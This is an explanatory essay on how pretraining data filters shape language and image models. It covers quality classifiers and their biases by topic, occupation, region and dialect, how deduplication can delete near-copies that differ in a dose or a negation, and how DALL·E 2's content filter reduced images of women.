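Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on articles that students had written for US high school newspapers. The articles were all one kind of writing by people of similar ages, which made them fairer to compare than, say, newspapers and online shops. The filter was more likely to class an article as high quality if it came from a larger school in a wealthier, better-educated and more urban area. The scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy and literary acclaim.

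In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They used what the owners had written there to identify each site's main topic and, where possible, its owner's occupation and country. They then ran ten filters on another page picked at random from each site: five quality filters that score text with a model, one set of hand-written rules, and four language detectors.

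Developers choose different cut-offs, so the team checked which pages would survive if a developer kept only the top 10% of each ranking, and which would be removed if the developer dropped only the bottom 10%. If scores were unrelated to topic and occupation, every percentage below would be about 10%.

| Reference set | Topic most often in the top 10% | Topic most often in the bottom 10% | Occupation most often in the top 10% | Occupation most often in the bottom 10% |
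|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (as for GPT-3) | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning and repair (22%) | Laureate (35%) | Wedding planner (21%) |

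These large gaps closely follow the reference sets. Reddit users often link to writing about software and games, and Wikipedia has many articles on science, film and music. Lucy and colleagues conclude that classifiers of this kind may work partly as topic filters. If a developer kept only the top 10% by the GPT-3-style classifier's scores, news and media would grow from 1.4% of the collection to 3.8%. The table shows the extremes among 50 topics and 780 occupations and other social roles, so the typical gap is smaller. But small samples don't explain the extremes, since there were about 1,700 home inspectors.

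The low-scoring pages include a good deal of advertising, which a developer might not miss, but also pages that may contain practical knowledge that encyclopedias and newspapers don't print. The Wikipedia classifier put 20% of dental assistants' pages in its bottom tenth, along with 19% of pages by people who call themselves "mama". In high-scoring occupations, pages that used more of the occupation's specialist words than average scored higher, but in the lowest-scoring occupations, such pages scored about the same or lower.

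The hand-written rules, first used for DeepMind's Gopher model, also removed some kinds of pages much more often than others. They removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from law sites, and 42% of jewelry designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. The most common reason was that a page had fewer than 50 words, the minimum the rules allow. Many of the rejected shop pages seem to have been mostly pictures and product names.

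All four classifiers in the table gave higher scores to more prestigious occupations, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23, and none of the four classifiers' scores correlated significantly with salary. The GPT-3-style classifier put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for editing.

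Region also made little difference to these four classifiers' scores. In regressions that held topic, page length and several other factors constant, continents differed by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. With the GPT-3-style classifier, the gap between news sites and cleaning and repair services was nearly a full standard deviation. Even so, all the factors together explained only 12% of the variation in that classifier's scores.

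Lucy and colleagues did not study race or dialect, but counts by Deas and colleagues suggest that the educational filter strongly affects African American English. The model they used to identify the dialect labelled about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, the general web dataset behind FineWeb-Edu, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a fall of about 97%. However, many of the lost documents were probably mislabelled lists of search terms, which an educational filter ought to drop. A formal reference set doesn't always lead to lower scores for the dialect. Of the few filters in Deas and colleagues' tests that did not favour White-aligned English, two had Wikipedia text in their reference sets.

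### How language detection drops English pages

Region makes a bigger difference at an earlier stage, language detection. One common detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. It rejected only about 5% of all pages in this test, so most English pages from either region passed.

Subject matter explains part of the gap. About 29% of the Eastern Asian websites belonged to a cluster about production equipment, and detectors tend to give low English scores to lists of products and specifications wherever they come from. But when Lucy and colleagues held topic and length constant, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four detectors. Its scores were 0.07 to 0.17 standard deviations below those of Africa, the baseline.

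To find out why, they read paragraphs that the detectors had not recognised as English. Some were English but contained many names of products, people or places outside the English-speaking countries. Others were in another language, because the page switched between languages or offered a translation. Developers usually apply the detector to the whole document, so an English page with a Chinese version underneath can score below the cut-off and be removed, including its English text. A developer could keep that text by scoring each paragraph separately, but this would not help with English paragraphs that the detector fails to recognise.

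The true losses are probably larger than *AboutMe* shows. Lucy and colleagues started from pages that another detector, fastText, had already scored above 0.5 for English, so the study left out English pages that failed that test. Some developers also set stricter limits, such as the 0.99 cut-off for C4, which used a different detector.

A perplexity filter can have a similar effect. Lucy and colleagues tested one that uses a small model trained on Wikipedia, and it gave pages from Asia lower scores than pages from any other continent. Its ranking of topics was close to that of the fastText language detector (a rank correlation of 0.86) and much less similar to that of the ordinary classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference set (0.38). The scoring method can therefore matter as much as the reference set.

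### What the score measures

Nait Saada and colleagues worked out what a classifier of this kind would compute if it were perfect. Let p_ref(x) be the probability density of a document x in the reference set (roughly, how common documents like it are there), and p_web(x) its density in the web text. After training on equal numbers from each, the best possible classifier gives the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

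The score rises with the ratio r(x), so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r(x). To score high, a document has to be more common in the reference set than on the web, not just common in the reference set.

Suppose document A has a density of 0.002 in the reference set and 0.001 on the web, while document B has 0.004 and 0.008. The ratio is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives scores of 0.67 and 0.33. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 keeps A and drops B, although B is twice as likely as A to appear in the reference set.

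Under this formula, a perfect classifier would penalise a rare kind of page only if it were even rarer in the reference set than on the web. Suppose a kind of page makes up one in 10,000 web pages. If it makes up one in 1,000 reference documents, its ratio is 10 and it scores 0.91. If it makes up one in 100,000, its ratio is 0.1 and it scores 0.09. If it is missing from the reference set, it scores 0. In *AboutMe*, news and media gained the most despite being one of the smallest topics. Real classifiers are less exact, and have to judge a rare kind of page by its resemblance to more common ones.

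A fixed cut-off removes every kind of document that scores below it and keeps the others in the same proportions to one another as on the web, not as in the reference set. If the developer keeps a fraction k of the web text, a kind of document x has density p_web(x)/k in the filtered data if it scores above the cut-off, and zero if it scores below.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered to different degrees, using five reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. The exception was the set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

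The team also measured each model's loss on the reference set, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text. If stricter filtering selected text more like the reference set, the loss should have kept falling. It did so only for ARC-Easy. For the other four reference sets, the loss fell and then rose. For two of those four, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

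One reference set, KnowledgePile, was divided into tenths by classifier score. As the cut-off became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. The classifier therefore in effect filters the reference set too, because models trained on its selections got worse at predicting some of the documents that the developer had chosen as examples of good text.

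Nait Saada and colleagues consider this an advantage. They argue that reference documents that resemble ordinary web text are likely to be the worst of the set, since the web contains so much noise. They also found that fine-tuning a larger model (training it further) on the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on the whole set did not. This is good evidence about which documents help with a science test, but weaker evidence that the other documents are bad. A patient's description of an unusual symptom could resemble ordinary web text because it uses everyday language, and this experiment can't be used to distinguish such a document from noise.

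Style affects the score as well. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. They ran three educational classifiers on both versions. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia classifiers rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages failed a threshold of 3 in their original form but passed after rewriting.

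The rewriting may really have improved some of those pages by removing menus and advertisements or clarifying muddled text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors. But average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined, which suggests that presentation affects scores whatever the topic. If so, a forum post could fail where an encyclopedia entry with the same facts would pass. The team did not test dialects or the English of second-language writers, where this effect would matter most.

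The fault lies partly in the grades the classifiers learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to grade 100 documents by the same written criteria, with three students per document. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. These documents' scores had all changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may differ on typical pages.

Classifiers can work in languages they were not trained on. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to score French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French, and a model trained on the pages it selected had a higher average test accuracy than one trained on those chosen by the French classifier. This is useful for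 the many languages that have too little good text for a reference set of their own. But Turki and colleagues cannot tell whether the classifier detects something like coherence or merely formatting that reference documents share across languages.

### The case for quality classifiers, and what it leaves out

Developers use quality classifiers because they improve test results for a given amount of computing. When computing is limited, a page of junk takes the place of a page from which the model could have learned more. Turki and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens each. Compared with no quality filtering, their best classifier raised average accuracy from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese and from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish. They also report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed only a tenth as many tokens to match models trained on 350 billion tokens of raw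 English text.

Well-chosen filters plainly help, but the benefit depends on the classifier. In tests by Li and colleagues, the classifier they adopted clearly raised a model's average score, but using one based on embeddings gave a slightly lower score than using none (27.2 against 27.5). These tests can address the complaint about rare material only if they would reveal a loss where there was one.

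Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, reported results test by test, which makes some losses visible. Gao trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web text filtered at six levels of strictness, using a copy of the GPT-3 method. Every training set contained 40 GB after filtering, so stricter filters required more raw text. Average accuracy over 13 tests rose at first and then fell, and on almost every test a less filtered model did better than the most heavily filtered one. The best level of filtering varied from test to test. Accuracy fell more suddenly on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, than on most other tests.

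Gao suspected that the filter was discarding whole kinds of text that were uncommon in its reference set of Reddit-linked pages. To check, Gao trained another classifier to recognise text resembling PubMed abstracts, which are summaries of biomedical papers, and measured the share of such text in each training set. That share fell as the filter became stricter, though it should have risen if the filter selected good writing in general. The decline began at a slightly milder level of filtering than the decline in PubMedQA accuracy. The share of text resembling books held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then fell sharply.

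This result comes close to showing that removing one kind of text makes a model worse at handling it. The evidence is still a correlation, because Gao did not put the biomedical text back to see whether accuracy recovered. The filter is also old. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gives science some of its highest scores, so a newer filter might well keep biomedical abstracts and remove something else.

Part of the gain from newer filters also comes from changing the mix of subjects. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. It worked out the mix that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces, then reproduced that mix without scoring individual pages for quality. This alone gave up to 84% of the filter's benefit, so much of what the filter does is supply more text on the subjects and in the formats that help with the tests. Reproducing the DCLM classifier's mix worked considerably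 less well, so that classifier's benefit must depend more on differences between individual pages.

Quality filters are often closely related to the tests used to evaluate them. The reference set that Turki and colleagues used includes a translated version of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and their test results include scores on versions of MMLU. Accuracy also rose on several other kinds of test, so this overlap doesn't explain the whole gain. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, compares how four classifiers rank test questions within a large web corpus. The classifiers that made training more efficient generally ranked the test questions higher. If test questions have leaked onto the web, such a filter will tend to keep them while discarding most other pages, and some of the improvement may come from models having already seen the questions.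 The Gaperon team's own classifier had little of this effect.

Some rare material is probably missing from the tests used to guide filter design. Deas and colleagues point out that these tests draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American English. A filter could remove all text in the dialect without lowering test scores.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether training on high-scoring text also helps a model with the low-scoring text that a filter removes. When they ranked web text by a quality classifier's score, models trained on the higher-scoring pages were not generally better at predicting the lower-scoring pages than models trained on those lower-scoring pages. The result was different for text they had deliberately made worse by shuffling the words of some documents. Models trained on collections with less shuffled text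 were mostly better even at predicting collections with more of it. The study measured prediction and not performance on a task, but it gives no reason to expect that gains on the tests will extend to a slice whose pages mostly score low.

Better average results justify filtering because they show that the selected text is more useful for the tests, but they are little evidence about rare material that the tests don't cover. *AboutMe* found uneven removal, but Lucy and colleagues trained no models, so the study doesn't show how that removal affects a model. Some website owners may also be glad to have their pages left out.

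A milder cut-off would reduce the risk. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters are useful mainly for removing bad text at scale, rather than for picking out a tiny "golden" subset. A filter that dropped only the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would still remove pages unevenly, but it would keep two-thirds of the home inspectors' pages.

The fixed-budget argument assumes that the developer can replace each discarded page with a better one, so it is also weaker where text is scarce. When Turki and colleagues kept only the top 10% of Arabic pages, they had so little text left that they repeated it ten times to fill the training run.

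## Deduplication: when near-copies differ in the detail that matters

A page can pass every filter described so far and still be removed by deduplication, which compares it with the other records in the dataset instead of with a word list or a reference set. Web data needs deduplication. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage of wedding advertising 61,036 times in C4, even though the dataset's makers had already tried to remove repeated text. But deduplication can put rare cases at risk, because two records can share nearly all their words and still differ in the part that matters, such as a dose, a date or the word "not".

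### Exact, fuzzy and semantic matching

In exact deduplication, a program computes a hash of each record (a short code that is identical for identical text) and keeps one record per hash. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English web dataset from the Chinese company Meituan. Exact matching alone cut the dataset from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Lee and colleagues used a version that works on parts of documents, deleting any passage of 50 tokens or more that already appears elsewhere.

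Exact matching can't confuse two doses unless the program simplifies the text first, as some do. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders before comparing passages, so that copies of the same template match. The saved text keeps its original numbers, but a passage containing "take 5 mg" now counts as a copy of an otherwise identical one containing "take 50 mg". The Tencent team exempts computer code from this step because numbers in code may be meaningful, but numbers in medical text may be meaningful too.

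Fuzzy deduplication looks for records that are nearly the same, usually with an algorithm called MinHash. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of words, typically five words long. The similarity of two documents A and B is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two combined, a ratio called the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Computing J for every pair of documents in a web crawl would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each run an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest for each document. Every run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that both documents have the same smallest number is J.

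The program repeats this with many hash functions. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 112 functions in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if their numbers matched for all eight functions in at least one group. For two documents with similarity J, the chance of a match is then 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% when J is 0.7 and 98.8% when J is 0.85.

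Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead of words, so it can match two differently worded pages about the same thing or two photographs of the same object. Developers use it for images and video as well as text. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), semantic deduplication removed about 30% of the training videos for a set of Nvidia models.

### How a dose disappears

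The instructions "give 5 mg by mouth every morning" and "give 50 mg by mouth every morning" each contain six two-word runs. They share four of these ("mg by", "by mouth", "mouth every" and "every morning") out of eight distinct runs, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 4/8, or 0.5. A typical filter would keep both.

The result changes when the dose is part of a longer document. With runs of five words, changing one word in the middle of a text alters only five runs, however long the text is. The table gives the similarity of two documents that differ in one word, assuming no run repeats, and the chance that they match at FineWeb's settings.

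| Length of each document | Runs shared | Jaccard index | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 21 of 31 | 0.68 | 47% |
| 50 words | 41 of 51 | 0.80 | 93% |
| 100 words | 91 of 101 | 0.90 | 99.97% |
| 200 words | 191 of 201 | 0.95 | Over 99.99% |

Adding a "not" to a 200-word document has almost the same effect, with 192 of 201 runs shared. Lee and colleagues follow MinHash with a second check, which counts how many tokens must change to turn one document into the other. That doesn't help here, because one changed word in 200 is an even smaller difference by this measure.

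Matching on characters makes the problem worse for short records. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, compares runs of three characters by default and uses a similarity threshold of 0.85. If a zero is added to a dose in a 40-character sentence, the two versions share about 36 of their 41 distinct runs, giving a similarity of 0.88, which is above the threshold.

Deduplication often picks the surviving copy at random, as Penedo and colleagues did when they kept one document from each group of duplicates. Suppose 20 leaflets give the usual dose of a drug and one gives a reduced dose for people with kidney disease. If all 21 match, the reduced dose has a one in 21 chance of staying in the dataset. A group can also contain documents that don't match each other, because the program puts A and B in the same group if both match C.

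Near-copies of this sort are common on the web. In C4, Lee and colleagues found many computer-generated pages that were identical except for dates or the names of places, businesses and products. One pair advertised flights from Halifax to Basel, "roughly 6 a week", and from Maui to Dubrovnik, "roughly 7 a week". *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) cites MinHash's ability to find licences that differ only in their named entities as a strength. Removing near-copies of advertisements and licences is reasonable, because a model gains little from another copy of the template. But word overlap alone can't distinguish them from pages of dosing instructions that differ only in the dose.

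### Why deduplication should help rare cases

Deduplication removes records because they have copies, and rare material usually has few. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 copies of a page about a common disease and one page about a rare disease. If the program classifies the two pages as different, it keeps one of each, and the rare page's share rises from 0.1% to 50%. If it wrongly classifies the rare page as another copy of the common one, the rare page has a one in 1,001 chance of being kept.

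The outcome therefore depends on whether the matching method can tell the rare record from the common ones. The method is more likely to fail if the threshold is loose, or if the embeddings represent a subject so poorly that different records look alike. Even perfect matching removes the information that many people copied one page and nobody copied another.

### What happened to the models

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.9% of the first model's output consisted of passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from that data. The figures for the other two were 0.19% and 0.14%. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same models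 and also found less memorisation after deduplication. This benefits privacy as well as originality, since copied text may contain personal details.

The models trained on deduplicated data predicted unique C4 pages about as well as the original model did, and the larger ones predicted Wikipedia text better. They did worse on test pages that had near-copies in the training data. This may only reflect the loss of an unfair advantage, since the original model had trained on nearly identical pages. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also reports higher loss for small models trained on deduplicated C4, but the test text came from C4 that had not been deduplicated, so the same explanation may apply.

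None of these measurements would reveal the loss of a dose, because a model that has learned the wrong number in a 200-word leaflet can still predict almost all of the leaflet correctly. Lee and colleagues say they did not investigate the negative consequences of deduplication, but they name some possible ones. It could make models worse at answering factual questions, which requires memorisation. Copied passages also often carry an attribution, which deduplication could remove while leaving the content.

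The best-known test of near-copies that differ in a meaningful way comes from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. In 2022 OpenAI reported that earlier versions had sometimes reproduced training images, all of which had near-duplicates in the data. One was a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, and its near-duplicates showed two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. OpenAI kept one image from each group of near-duplicates, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset.

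OpenAI worried that removing near-duplicate images would harm its model, since near-identical drawings of clocks showing different times might have helped it learn to tell the time. It therefore trained one model on the full dataset and another on the deduplicated data, and human evaluators slightly preferred the second. OpenAI had earlier found a few hundred copied images when it tested a model with 50,000 prompts from the training set. When it repeated the search with the model trained on deduplicated data, it found none.

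OpenAI reports only an overall preference between the two models. That preference is good evidence that removing a quarter of the images did not harm the model in general, but weak evidence about clocks, because OpenAI reports no test of whether either model could draw a requested time.

### Repetition as a sign of quality

The strongest evidence that deduplication can hurt comes from FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English dataset built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, from the newest to the oldest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them scored little better than models trained on data that still contained the duplicates.

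To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from 2013, from which deduplication had removed about 90% of the text. They trained one model on the remaining 31 billion tokens and another on 171 billion tokens of deleted text that had been deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the deleted text did better. Reading samples, the researchers found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the kept data than in the deleted data. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models.

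A copy of each deleted page remained in some other snapshot, so deduplication only reduced the page's weight in the dataset. A useful page that had stayed online for years and appeared in 50 snapshots now counted as much as a page of keywords that appeared once. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

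This result complicates the argument that deduplication helps rare cases. Removing copies increased the share of unique text, but much of the unique text on the web is junk. Deduplication increases the share of both useful and worthless rare examples, which Feldman described as hard to tell apart.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that removing repeated text may harm factual knowledge most. They trained 30-billion-parameter models on versions of FineWeb-Edu and tested them on eight benchmarks. Keeping only one copy of each passage that was still repeated after document-level MinHash deduplication raised the average score from 51.5 to 52.1. But scores fell on two tests of factual questions, from 27.7 to 24.3 on Natural Questions and from 77.9 to 77.4 on TriviaQA. Though the TriviaQA drop is small enough to be chance, the results fit the earlier evidence that models learn a fact better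 the more often it appears in their training data.

### When embeddings decide what counts as a copy

SemDeDup, the standard method of semantic deduplication, groups images with similar embeddings into clusters so that it only has to compare images within each cluster. It treats images as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and keeps the one farthest from the cluster's centre. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, studied SemDeDup's effect on LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images. Following earlier work, they set the threshold to remove half the dataset. A threshold chosen this way depends on how much computing the developer wants to save, and may be looser than one chosen to catch real copies.

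The researchers trained one model on the full data and one on the half that SemDeDup kept. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (89.9% and 89.7%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses). The researchers also trained a third model, using a variant they call FairDeDup. From each group of duplicates, FairDeDup keeps the image that best matches whichever of 110 descriptions of people is least represented so far. The descriptions combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity.

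LAION has no labels for perceived gender, skin tone or age, so the team measured changes in composition by running both methods on FACET, a smaller set of photographs that has these labels. The first three rows of the table give the share of people outside the largest group. The other rows give the difference between groups in how often the models trained on LAION recognised a person's occupation or role.

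| | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share outside the largest gender group | 32.9% | 31.9% | 32.3% |
| Share outside the largest skin-tone group | 51.3% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| Share outside the largest age group | 44.7% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Gender gap, average over roles | 10.4 points | 11.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Gender gap, worst role | 30.3 points | 34.6 points | 29.8 points |
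| Skin-tone gap, average over roles | 10.0 points | 11.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Skin-tone gap, worst role | 35.4 points | 34.2 points | 32.0 points |
| Gap between middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 points | 5.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Gap between middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 points | 9.6 points | 8.7 points |

SemDeDup reduced the minority shares by only about one percentage point, but did so consistently over ten repetitions. In the trained models, gender gaps grew, age gaps shrank slightly, and the skin-tone gap grew on average but shrank in the worst case. Gender imbalance also grew in the results of a separate image-search test. Each dataset had only one model trained on it, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The figures for minority shares cannot explain the gender gap, because they come from a different set of images.

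The study supports the narrower conclusion that equal average accuracy after deduplication doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for each group. It also shows that the choice of which copy to keep can affect results, since FairDeDup removed the same amount of data as SemDeDup and did better on most of the measures. Slyman and colleagues note that both methods inherit any bias in the embeddings.

For text, Li, Zhou and colleagues measured how often pages with similar embeddings are not duplicates. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge pairs of pages that the best of four embedding models rated as highly similar. Even among pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were not duplicates, and the share rose to 85% for pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. The team warns that technical pages are especially likely to be mistaken for duplicates because they share so much specialist vocabulary.

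Their definition of a duplicate is also broad enough to include tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for different states, which they call semantically equivalent. These pages are not equivalent for someone who wants to know the tax rate in a small jurisdiction. Yet their models did worse without semantic deduplication, so removing such pages probably helps on average. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue: as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning push their training in the same direction, even when the wording differs.

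### Medical and safety data

*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) directly tested whether deduplication helps with rare diseases. The corpus was the output of language models that had extracted facts from 167,034 patient case reports. About 79% of it was redundant, mostly because the software had pasted text from the original report into each extracted record. Patients with complicated cases generated more records, so text from their reports appeared more often.

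The researchers trained a medical language model on the raw corpus and on a deduplicated version, using the same number of tokens each time, and tested how well it could find disease names in text. They had expected rare diseases to benefit most. Deduplication raised the overall score from 0.672 to 0.701 on one benchmark, where 1 is perfect, and from 0.603 to 0.617 on another, but it had no clear effect on diseases that were rare in the corpus. The score for those diseases rose by 0.012 on the first benchmark and fell by 0.012 on the second, and neither change was reliable.

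They removed mostly exact copies, so the test provides little evidence about near-copies. But in a sample of 76,400 generated texts, they found that fuzzy matching would have marked another 1.5% as duplicates. About one in eight of those differed from their match only in a number, such as the patient's age. These are few records, but a hospital would want to know which ones they were.

Developers of safety classifiers also deduplicate their training data. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, includes a procedure for removing redundant samples. Near-copies can be particularly valuable for training these classifiers. A request to write a scam email and a request to write a warning about one may share most of their words but need opposite labels, and a classifier learns the distinction from seeing both.

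### Softer methods and the strength of the objection

Some newer methods reduce the influence of repeated text without deleting all the copies. *SoftDedup* (2024) keeps every document but gives common text less weight in training. Models trained this way matched the baseline with at least 26% fewer training steps. A leaflet with an unusual dose would stay in the data, though it may get less weight because the rest of its wording is common.

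Wang and colleagues chose how many copies of a passage to keep based on its frequency and length. With their settings, the method keeps both copies of a short passage that occurs twice, about a dozen if it occurs 33 times, and one if it occurs 1,000 times. This gave an average score of 52.9, compared with 52.1 for keeping one copy of everything, and the Natural Questions score recovered to 28.1. But the method keeps only one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more, and it ignores numbers when matching passages. One version of a long dosing paragraph could therefore still replace all the others, even if their doses differ.

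*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 1,000 languages that repeats some documents after deduplication. Penedo and colleagues kept one document from each group of duplicates and recorded the group's original size. They then used their quality rules to judge which group sizes contained the best text, and repeated those documents up to ten times. Documents that had never had a copy, and those with the most copies, tended to be worse, so they appeared only once. Repeating documents this way generally improved the models. It restores the weight of a common page but not the variants that deduplication deleted, since it repeats only the surviving copy. It also gives a unique page on a rare subject the lowest weight.

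*CuraWeb* requires more evidence before deleting a page. Each similar page adds 2 to 8 points, depending on how similar it is, and the program deletes a page only if its total exceeds 10, so one match is never enough. Among the most similar pages, this reduced the share of wrong matches from 37.5% to 28.0%. But a rare variant of a common template has hundreds of similar pages, so the program would still delete it.

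Deduplication greatly reduces memorisation, and in most of these comparisons the models trained on deduplicated data were as good or better on average, so the general case against it is weak. Keeping exactly one copy of everything is considerably harder to defend, because FineWeb and the Tencent experiments both found that some repetition is useful. Based on the arithmetic, common settings almost certainly delete near-copies that differ in a crucial detail, but these experiments didn't test whether models then get the detail wrong. Without waiting for that test, a developer of a medical model could compare doses, dates and negations separately, and treat two records as duplicates only if those match exactly.

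## Image filters: how removing sexual content also removed women

OpenAI removed about 5% of DALL·E 2's training images that a filter had classed as violent or sexual. It measured how the filter changed the set of captions, trained models with and without the filter, and tried to correct the side effects. Few other developers have published all three steps for one filter.

### Why the filter removed harmless pictures

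OpenAI wrote a description of the images it wanted to exclude, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, and trained classifiers on these examples. People then labelled more images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. To find false alarms, they labelled images that a classifier had flagged at a very sensitive setting. To find misses, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual images these versions tended to misclassify, and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones.

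OpenAI set the final thresholds to lose harmless images rather than keep bad ones. It reasoned that further training can teach a model something new, whereas making a model forget is much harder. As a result, most of the removed images did not break its content policy. A sensitive classifier tends to remove mostly harmless images when its target is rare. For example, if 1% of images are violent or sexual, a classifier that catches 99% of those but also flags 4% of the rest will remove about 5% of the dataset, and four in five of the removed images will be harmless.

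OpenAI tested the filter by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, while the filtered version generated almost exclusively men.

The classifiers looked only at images, but OpenAI could measure their effect by comparing word frequencies in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may be biased. The word counts can't separate these two causes, and better classifiers would fix only the second.

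The change in the counts also seems too small to explain why nearly every chief executive in the model's images was a man. If captions had mentioned women and men equally often before filtering, women would still account for about 48% of the mentions afterwards. The filter may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women at work, or the model may have exaggerated a majority in its data. OpenAI does not report a count of the pictures themselves, so the size of the filter's effect on this prompt is uncertain.

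### Correcting the balance with weights

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example is a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs. A filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. If each remaining dog picture counts twice in the training loss, the model learns as though cats and dogs were equally common.

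Real images don't come sorted into categories like these, so OpenAI trained another classifier. It drew images at random from the filtered and unfiltered datasets, in equal proportions, and the classifier learned to estimate which dataset an image had come from. Each image in the filtered dataset then got the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Images like it make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered data as of the filtered data, so counting each one four times restores their original share.

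A quality classifier estimates the same kind of ratio, but its developer uses it to decide what to discard. In the first section's notation, the weight for images of type x is A/a(x), the overall retention rate divided by the rate for that type. In the cats and dogs example, the filter keeps 37.5% of all images, so dogs get a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, the same two-to-one correction.

OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak by fitting a linear model to the embeddings of a small version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A stronger classifier might have learned the content filter's exact rule. Every remaining image had passed that rule, so a perfect classifier would have given them all the same weight, about 0.95, and the correction would have done nothing. The weak classifier could detect only broad categories, so it gave extra weight to the remaining images in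 categories that had lost a lot of them.

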